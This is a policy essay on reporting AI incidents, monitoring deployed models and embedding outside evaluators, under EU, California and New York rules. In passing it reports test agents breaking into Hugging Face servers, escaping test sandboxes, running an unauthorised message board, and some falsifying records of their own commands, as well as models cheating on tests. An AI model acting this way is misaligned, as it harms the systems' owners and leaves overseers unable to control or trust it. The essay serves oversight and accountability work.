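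Publishing is voluntary, as OpenAI acknowledges. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the EU code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but says that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

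### Failures before release

If "deployment" means public release, monitoring deployed systems would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was testing the agents and never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The Medicare agent was also internal, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the first six cases the company published all occurred during training or evaluation.

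Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a US company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing if the behaviour has caused no data breach or other concrete harm.

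An agent under test can be more dangerous than the same model in a finished product. The tester may remove safeguards to measure its abilities, give it tasks it can't complete and let it work for much longer than a customer would. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

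It might make more sense to start monitoring once a system can affect people outside the test. Whether its developers meant it to have internet access is a poor guide to that, because the ExploitGym agents weren't supposed to have any. OpenAI now aims to monitor every use in which a model is connected to tools, whether or not the model is for sale. This policy would have covered both break-ins, but it would exclude a model that only writes answers to a fixed list of questions.

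### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI proposed changes to the law in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Zaheed Kara argues in the paper that current rules don't reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that independent people investigate them or that other companies learn from them. The table lists his seven recommendations with the events they would address and an objection to each.

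| Recommendation | Relevance to the 2026 cases | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's alerts in June and early July | Trivial reports could swamp officials |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Both break-ins | Many tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI decided what METR could examine | Investigators would see trade secrets and dangerous techniques |
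| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face couldn't identify its intruder | An agent using stolen credentials can evade identification |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Old records revealed the Medicare breach | Storage is expensive, and records may contain private data |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia | Companies might escape responsibility for harm |
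| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding a serious compromise | Published details could help attackers |

The objection to near-miss reports is strongest if every attempt to cheat on a test must be reported. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI says it sometimes wants them to find shortcuts. A narrower rule could cover only agents that get past a barrier meant to contain them, whether or not they harm anyone. The agents' internet access in May would have qualified. A test of whether an agent can escape into a dummy network would not need reporting unless the agent also escaped the dummy network. The number of reports may be manageable, since METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

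Fried and Sabin note that many security experts argue basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which had given large numbers of agents the same login credentials for the server where the agents built their message board. It is a less persuasive argument against reporting, because other developers can learn from a report which precaution was missing. Chen attributed the incidents to insufficient controls and to models improving faster than OpenAI expected.

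Better identification would have helped Hugging Face most. If it could have traced the intruder to OpenAI on 13 July, it could have contacted the company a week before the two established the connection. An agent that is trying to hide won't identify itself, so the information would have to come from something it can't easily change, such as a developer's record of its outgoing traffic. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) made a related proposal that developers and deployers keep specified data and give it to investigators on request.

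METR's investigation shows the value and limits of working by invitation. METR took no payment, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI invited it back twice to fill gaps in the data. However, OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

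METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but might also get less help. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions during a busy period and changed technical limits so that METR could analyse the transcripts quickly, whereas a company facing penalties might leave its lawyers to respond.

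Legal protection for early reports could reduce that problem if it is narrow. A regulator could promise not to base a fine on a developer's prompt first report, but Hugging Face or the Australian government could still seek compensation for the break-in. A developer that hid an incident or destroyed its records would get no protection.

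## What voluntary frameworks and company policies ask for

Some of Kara's proposals had already been published before the incidents that prompted Kara to make them. In October 2023, the UK and the G7 group of large democracies each published a voluntary list of safety practices for companies building the most capable AI models. Both lists include vulnerability reporting and monitoring after release. The UK's list also includes telling governments about near misses, even those involving systems the developer hasn't deployed.

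### The UK's list

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine processes. Many leading companies had already promised six of them in July 2023, including a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The government suggested two more, including monitoring for misuse, but said it wasn't requiring any particular combination.

The government uses "vulnerability" broadly, to mean any unidentified safety or security problem in a released system. Its examples include jailbreaks and leaks of private data, but also bias and "performance issues", such as a healthcare chatbot that harms patients with incorrect information. The pharmacy chatbot's dosage error would therefore qualify, although nearly all the company programmes that mention false answers exclude reports of them. The government wants outsiders' reports as "a complement to robust evaluation and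 risk assessment processes", and its chapter on reporting doesn't discuss monitoring.

Other chapters recommend monitoring for three purposes. Developers should watch for anything that might change their assessment of a model's risks, for instance after they give it access to new tools. They should look for patterns of misuse. For security, they should also log what people type and keep measuring how well the system performs.

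According to the security chapter, a decline in performance may mean that someone is attacking the system or that the system is receiving data unlike the data it was trained on, and the developer should investigate either way. Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 of the chatbot's answers each week, and the share they judge correct falls from 98% to 95%. An attacker may have planted false entries in the medicines database that the chatbot consults, or a flu outbreak may have brought in unfamiliar questions. Tampering is the more likely cause if the wrong answers all rely on a few recently edited entries, while the new questions are probably the cause if most of the wrong answers are about flu. The security team and the people responsible for quality can use the same weekly figure without knowing in advance which problem it will reveal.

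The UK government leaves out a third explanation, that the developer broke something itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Some attacks also don't reduce performance. A thief who uses the leaking prompt gets other customers' prescriptions while everyone else's answers stay as accurate as before. The input logs are more useful here because, as the government points out, some attacks rely on repeated queries.

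The document gives a reason for each practice but none for having both. It comes closest when it suggests monitoring for misuse because managing risk will probably take more than the companies had promised. That supports watching people who abuse a model, but it doesn't show that a developer with a good reporting channel would miss malfunctions.

### The G7 code and the NIST framework

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers both monitoring and vulnerability reports in the second of its eleven actions. Organisations should monitor deployed systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, to a degree that suits the level of risk. The G7 also encourages them to "consider" helping users and other outsiders find and report problems, for example by offering bounties, contests or prizes. Monitoring is therefore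 the main request, and a bounty is one possible way to supplement it. The G7 also encourages organisations to document reported incidents and work with others on fixes.

Combining the two practices in one action makes sense because a company has to investigate and fix a fault however it learns of it. But the G7 doesn't explain why a company would need both, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that it doesn't. The fourth action asks companies to share information about incidents with each other, governments, researchers and civil society, while protecting intellectual property.

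NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Organisations that follow it monitor how a system behaves in production and give users and affected communities a way to report problems. Their monitoring plan should include collecting and evaluating user reports, as well as responding to incidents. User reports are therefore an input to monitoring, a closer connection than in the UK document. Sidhu and colleagues cite the framework for the points that developers and deployers have the main responsibility for monitoring and that they also need information from users, auditors and researchers. However, the framework mostly lists results to achieve and leaves the method to each organisation, and Rao and colleagues' later review for NIST found no trusted standards for monitoring.

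Sidhu and colleagues argue for combining monitoring with reports. They call automated detection necessary but not sufficient, because companies may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly, in which case they depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Their main figure, the share of Microsoft's AI incidents that people reported, includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers, but their reasoning about thinly spread harm doesn't depend on that figure.

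### Eleven developers' published policies

In a survey published in July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues examined how eleven developers' frameworks address monitoring and other practices. They recorded whether each document explicitly described a practice, mentioned it only vaguely or without operational detail, or didn't mention it.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
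| Other reporting channels | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Red teaming (testing by simulated attack) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Downstream attribution | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Only four companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA, explicitly describe both bug bounties and output monitoring. Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic and OpenAI are explicit about bounties but vague about monitoring outputs. The G7, by contrast, emphasizes monitoring more than bounties. A company may find it easier to be specific about a bounty because outsiders need to know the rules to take part. They don't need to know how its monitoring works, and a detailed description could help people evade it.

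A company whose policy explicitly mentions output monitoring could still miss the dosage error. Amazon's system blocks or modifies content that conflicts with its rules on responsible AI, but a polite answer with the wrong dose might not conflict with them. Microsoft's policy is more promising for ordinary malfunctions because it requires product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting user feedback and dealing with problems that appear after release.

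"Downstream attribution" broadly means being able to trace what happens to a model's output after it leaves the developer. Two companies are credited with it: NVIDIA, which embeds watermarks that identify its models' output, and Microsoft, which sells tools that customers can use to monitor the applications they build. Hugging Face could not have used either method to find out whose agent had broken into its servers.

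Companies' practice can be better or worse than these documents suggest. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic reports on how it detected people misusing Claude, along with figures for banned accounts. Sidhu and colleagues classed OpenAI as vague on outputs, although it has had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for bad behaviour. Some of their classifications were also difficult to make. They counted Magic as having no reporting channel apart from bounties, but their paper's own summary mentions a web form for submitting suspected vulnerabilities.

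### Promises about incidents

Company policies have less detail on what happens after a company finds a serious failure. In a November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level provides. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both depend on what a model can do, so a model giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine, or even an agent breaking into a computer system, wouldn't necessarily trigger either.

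OpenAI has since filled part of this gap with the disclosure policy it published in September 2026, which covers misaligned behaviour. The policy might not apply to a model that gives a wrong dose because it has lost track of a child's age, since that model isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that affect national security or public safety, which is narrower than the sharing the G7 code describes. The institute found few details of how the companies use the agreement.

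OpenAI told the institute that it aims to respond to incidents in a "rapid, coordinated way" and can withdraw a model worldwide, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Chinese developer Z.ai made a promise that is easier to check. It said that it could restore an earlier model everywhere within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year and had run at least one live emergency drill, whose records an outsider could ask to see.

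### Who checks the monitoring?

Users can test a reporting channel by sending a report. They can't test a company's monitoring this way, and it may have failed even when nothing seems wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders therefore need to see inside the company. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, points out that many risks depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model and on how the company responds to what they find. OpenAI had failed on both counts before the Hugging Face break-in, and a test of the finished model just before release would not have revealed either failure.

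METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, in early 2026, of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored them. METR needed their approval for what it disclosed. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own staff had presumably missed.

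In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company followed its safety practices and to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving this access to a METR team in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders who don't own shares in the company to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which has itself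 been affected by a monitoring failure.

METR's six-person team at Anthropic has desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

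The power to redact soon proved important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It didn't test monitoring, but it shows how the arrangement works. METR could give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

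Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks the science of these risks is too immature for evaluators just to certify that a company is safe, and wants the evidence published so that others can learn to judge it. There is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence about monitoring, because a list of the actions a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including the agents. But other developers couldn't improve their own monitoring if all they learned from a report was that the company's was "adequate".

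### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has access to the internal resources its assessment requires, which may include source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Two of the assessments deal directly with monitoring. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Its team of six will work there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce, a research group, has six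 weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to the group's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the limits on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction on employee statements could matter a great deal for monitoring, because an engineer might mention that colleagues routinely ignore a certain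 alert, and there may be no document that proves it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. An assessor that can see only what its agreed task requires may miss a system that nobody thought to include. If OpenAI had set up a similar review in June and limited it to coding agents, the assessors might have had no reason to ask about ExploitGym.

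Gyges (2026) made a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before Anthropic announced its terms. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the companies socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's later promise not to veto reports answers part of this objection. But METR still works there by invitation, without the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

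OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, which is understandable after the summer's break-ins. They also leave a large gap, because nobody has announced a comparable check on whether OpenAI would notice ChatGPT giving the public wrong dosage advice.

Such a check would be feasible. In 2023, the UK government suggested that developers regularly assess how often and how quickly their monitoring detects problems, partly through random audits of logs. A random audit would rarely turn up a wrong dose, so an assessor could insert 200 wrong doses into copies of real conversations and run the copies through the monitor. If the monitor flagged 160, the assessor could estimate that it catches between 74% and 86% of errors like these. The assessor could also measure how long an alert took to reach someone with the authority to withdraw the update.

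## What the law requires in the EU, California and New York

Companies can drop or weaken voluntary promises whenever they like, but the EU, California and New York have turned some of these promises into legal duties. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only the EU and China required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. California passed SB 53 that September, and New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

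The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems and for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. High-risk systems have sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, or are built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whatever people use them for. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these models can meet their duties.

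| Rules | Must the developer monitor? | Must it accept outside reports? | What must it report? | By when? | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | Yes, under a written plan | No public channel required | Serious incidents | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | It must "keep track of" serious incidents | Not specified | Serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
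| EU code of practice (Commitment 9) | Yes | Yes | Serious incidents, in more detail | 2 to 15 days, then updates | When a company signs |
| California, SB 53 | No separate duty | No, but the public can report to the state | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No separate duty | No | The same four kinds | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

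### High-risk systems and the 2026 postponement

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs for as long as it is in use. The data may come from deployers and other sources, so they can include complaints, but a developer could comply without inviting reports from the public.

Under Article 73, the developer reports serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

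- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident can count even if no attacker was involved. If the pharmacy chatbot were a high-risk system, a wrong dose that put a child in hospital would count, even though the parent gave the medicine. The error would not count if a pharmacist caught it in time.

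The developer has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other cases. The first report can be incomplete, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. Until it has informed the authorities, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A developer that withdraws a faulty update should therefore keep a copy of it.

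The EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems just before the first of them were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the main requirements for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they kept their original date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026.

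Even so, they seem to cover almost nothing yet. The postponed sections include most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly later. A hiring tool released in 2026 could stay outside the rules for years if its developer didn't significantly change the design. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. It is unclear whether a routine update, such as the one that caused the dosage error, would count as a significant change.

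The delay also covers a separate article that requires deployers to tell the developer at once when they identify a serious incident. Until that article applies, a pharmacy chain that learned of a poisoned child might have no duty under the Act to tell the developer.

The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Developers can then design monitoring to suit their products, which is sensible because the right measurements vary so much. However, regulators may find it harder to compare plans.

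The pharmacy chatbot would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval. Its developer might argue that it only provides information. Even if regulators disagreed, the main requirements wouldn't apply until August 2028.

### The most capable general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires their developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Developers need some way of finding incidents to keep track of them, but Article 55 doesn't specify how much monitoring is required.

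The code of practice is more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Commitment 9, companies that sign must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. They must also give users, other companies and third parties a clear way to report such incidents. A report to the authorities sets out the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action.

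The code gives developers between two and fifteen days to report an incident. The two-day deadline is for disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't list separately, have a five-day deadline. Developers then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep the records for at least five years.

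Of the five sets of rules, only the code expressly calls for all three measures: monitoring, a way for outsiders to report problems, and incident reports. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta refused to when it came out in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

If the pharmacy's chatbot used a model with systemic risk and gave a wrong dose that put a child in hospital, the incident would probably be reportable under Article 55, whether or not the chatbot itself was high-risk. Article 55 would not apply if the chatbot used a smaller model without systemic risk.

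### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. Its strictest rules cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Merken and Scarcella report that fines can reach $1 million per violation.

These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring monitoring. The state can penalise a company for ignoring its own framework, but this requirement is weak if the framework commits the company to little. Members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, even if the developer doesn't want to hear from them.

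The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If thirty children were hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice, that would not meet the definition.

New York originally planned its own threshold, the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the amended RAISE Act instead uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. It gives developers less time to report than California's law does, but it doesn't cover more kinds of events. Neither state's law would require developers to report the dosage error.

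### When the clock starts

Nearly all these deadlines depend on what the developer knows.

| Rules | The clock starts when | Duty that could reveal an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | The developer or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" | Monitoring under Article 72 |
| Article 55 | No fixed start | Keeping track of serious incidents |
| Code of practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | Monitoring, outside reports and a watch on public sources |
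| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | Whatever its own framework promises |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it in December 2025 | Whatever its own framework promises |

A reporting duty on its own gives a less careful developer more time to report. Suppose two developers release equally faulty medical systems on 1 June, and each system puts a child in hospital on 5 June. The first developer checks its logs, connects the fault with the harm on 11 June and has until 26 June to report. The second keeps no useful records and learns about the child from a newspaper on 1 September, so it has until 16 September. If no newspaper covers the story, it may never have a deadline.

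A duty to monitor removes that advantage because failing to monitor is itself a breach. A regulator that learns of the second child could ask for the developer's monitoring plan and find that nobody had followed it. This is the legal case for pairing Article 72 with Article 73, and it holds even if monitoring misses some faults. The developer has to show that it made a reasonable attempt.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the developer to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The developer has at most fifteen days, and the phrase "where applicable, the deployer" suggests that this period can sometimes begin when a deployer, such as a pharmacy chain, learns of the incident. That gives the developer a reason to make sure its customers tell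 it about incidents.

The state laws leave more room for delay. A company could "determine" that an incident occurred well after first suspecting it, and a company that wants more time can keep investigating. Federal rules on cyberattacks leave similar room. Merken and Scarcella explain that listed companies have four business days to disclose an attack, counted from when they determine that it matters to investors.

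A legislature could instead start the reporting period when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. Regulators would then have to decide how much monitoring a competent developer does, and NIST's review found no trusted standards for that. It is probably easier to require a monitoring plan and check whether the developer followed it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several European organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements. The Omnibus gives the AI Office some of the powers it would need to do this for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office can inspect company premises, demand explanations and order a company to preserve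 data, although such an order can't recover logs the company never kept.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI told the EU authorities about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The state requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in was not one of them.

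| California's category | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or takes them, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents took private code, and nobody was reported hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The known damage was far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again without reported injuries |
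| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records of their commands, but the effect on catastrophic risk is debatable |

The last category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to test whether models could exploit software, so the exclusion might not have applied. The duty to report would then depend on whether falsified transcripts and an unauthorised message board materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The result would probably be the same under New York's law, which uses the same categories. Its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported.

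Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even this one had to be reported. The disagreement is understandable because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention hacking. The break-in counts only if it led to one of the harms the definition lists, most plausibly serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, such as the rules on personal data.

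Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as Taylor Wessing describes it, the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on how permanent the damage is. That guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the same test would give a mixed result here, because Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials but couldn't undo the exposure of its private code. The case for reporting is much stronger under the code of practice, which lists cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the five-day limit would have required a report by 25 July.

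A similar event could fall outside the Act in at least two ways. Agents might escape a test environment and reach the internet without damaging anything, so there would be no listed harm. The Act also generally excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. If an unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

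Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, involving the online software registry RubyGems. A week earlier, independent researchers had published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The company had also filed no report about the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, and noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

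The RubyGems case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company is late, because only OpenAI's internal records could show when it learned of the activity. If it first learned from the researchers, a fifteen-day limit would not yet have expired when Euractiv published, but if its staff knew in May, any deadline had passed months before.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. A regulator can therefore obtain information about an incident below the reporting threshold, but only if it knows enough to ask for it.

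### The case for narrow thresholds

A narrow threshold has advantages. Every report creates work for the authority as well as the company. Under Article 73, the authority has seven days after a notification to take appropriate measures, which may be manageable for a few deaths a year but not for thousands of wrong answers. Developers also need to know in advance what the law requires, especially when they face fines. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized several terms in the EU's definition as vague or undefined. California's categories are easier to apply because people seldom disagree about whether someone was injured.

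Developers of certain high-risk systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Otherwise, companies could spend the first days of an emergency filling in several forms about the same event.

When developers only have to report incidents that cause serious harm, regulators learn of problems late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as the first purpose of reporting and accountability as the second. A threshold that requires serious harm suits accountability much better than early warning, which is part of the case for reporting near misses as well.

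A reporting threshold can be narrow without depending on injuries. A law could require a report whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer, even if it does little damage. This rule would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. It would not cover answers that give wrong doses, for which the number of confirmed dangerous answers might be a better trigger.

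### Testing the duties against past incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) tried to measure whether these duties work in practice. The study started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring a deployed system. Software then searched each incident's records and news reports for evidence that someone had met nine requirements drawn from the AI Act, NIST's voluntary framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For example, words about recalls or shutdowns counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

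The software found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of the incidents. It also found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents it classified as serious enough for Article 73. Companies did better at reacting, since 57.5% of the incidents involved a recall, suspension or other withdrawal, usually after harm had occurred.

Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the other 456 to light. The study rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

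This comparison is weaker than it looks because the software used the method of detection as part of its evidence for monitoring. An incident found by a company's own monitoring was likely to pass almost by definition. The study's statistical test confirms that the difference is too large to be chance, but it can't show that monitoring made companies comply with anything else. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies that monitor may be better run in general, and that the database probably omits many faults that companies found and fixed privately.

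The 77.1% is not a rate of lawbreaking either. Article 72 did not apply to anyone before August 2026, and the sample includes incidents outside the EU and systems that may not be high-risk. News stories rarely describe a company's internal checks or its confidential reports to regulators. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their method can't replace a legal judgement, but they still label many of these cases "non-compliant". They leave comparing the software's ratings with experts' ratings to future work.

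They also suggest that binding rules backed by penalties seem to outperform voluntary ones, but their overall figures don't support this. They found high alignment with NIST's voluntary framework in 48.8% of incidents. They could confirm GDPR compliance in only 3.7% of the 219 incidents the GDPR covered, mostly because the public record contained too little evidence. The two sets of requirements are also too different for a fair comparison.

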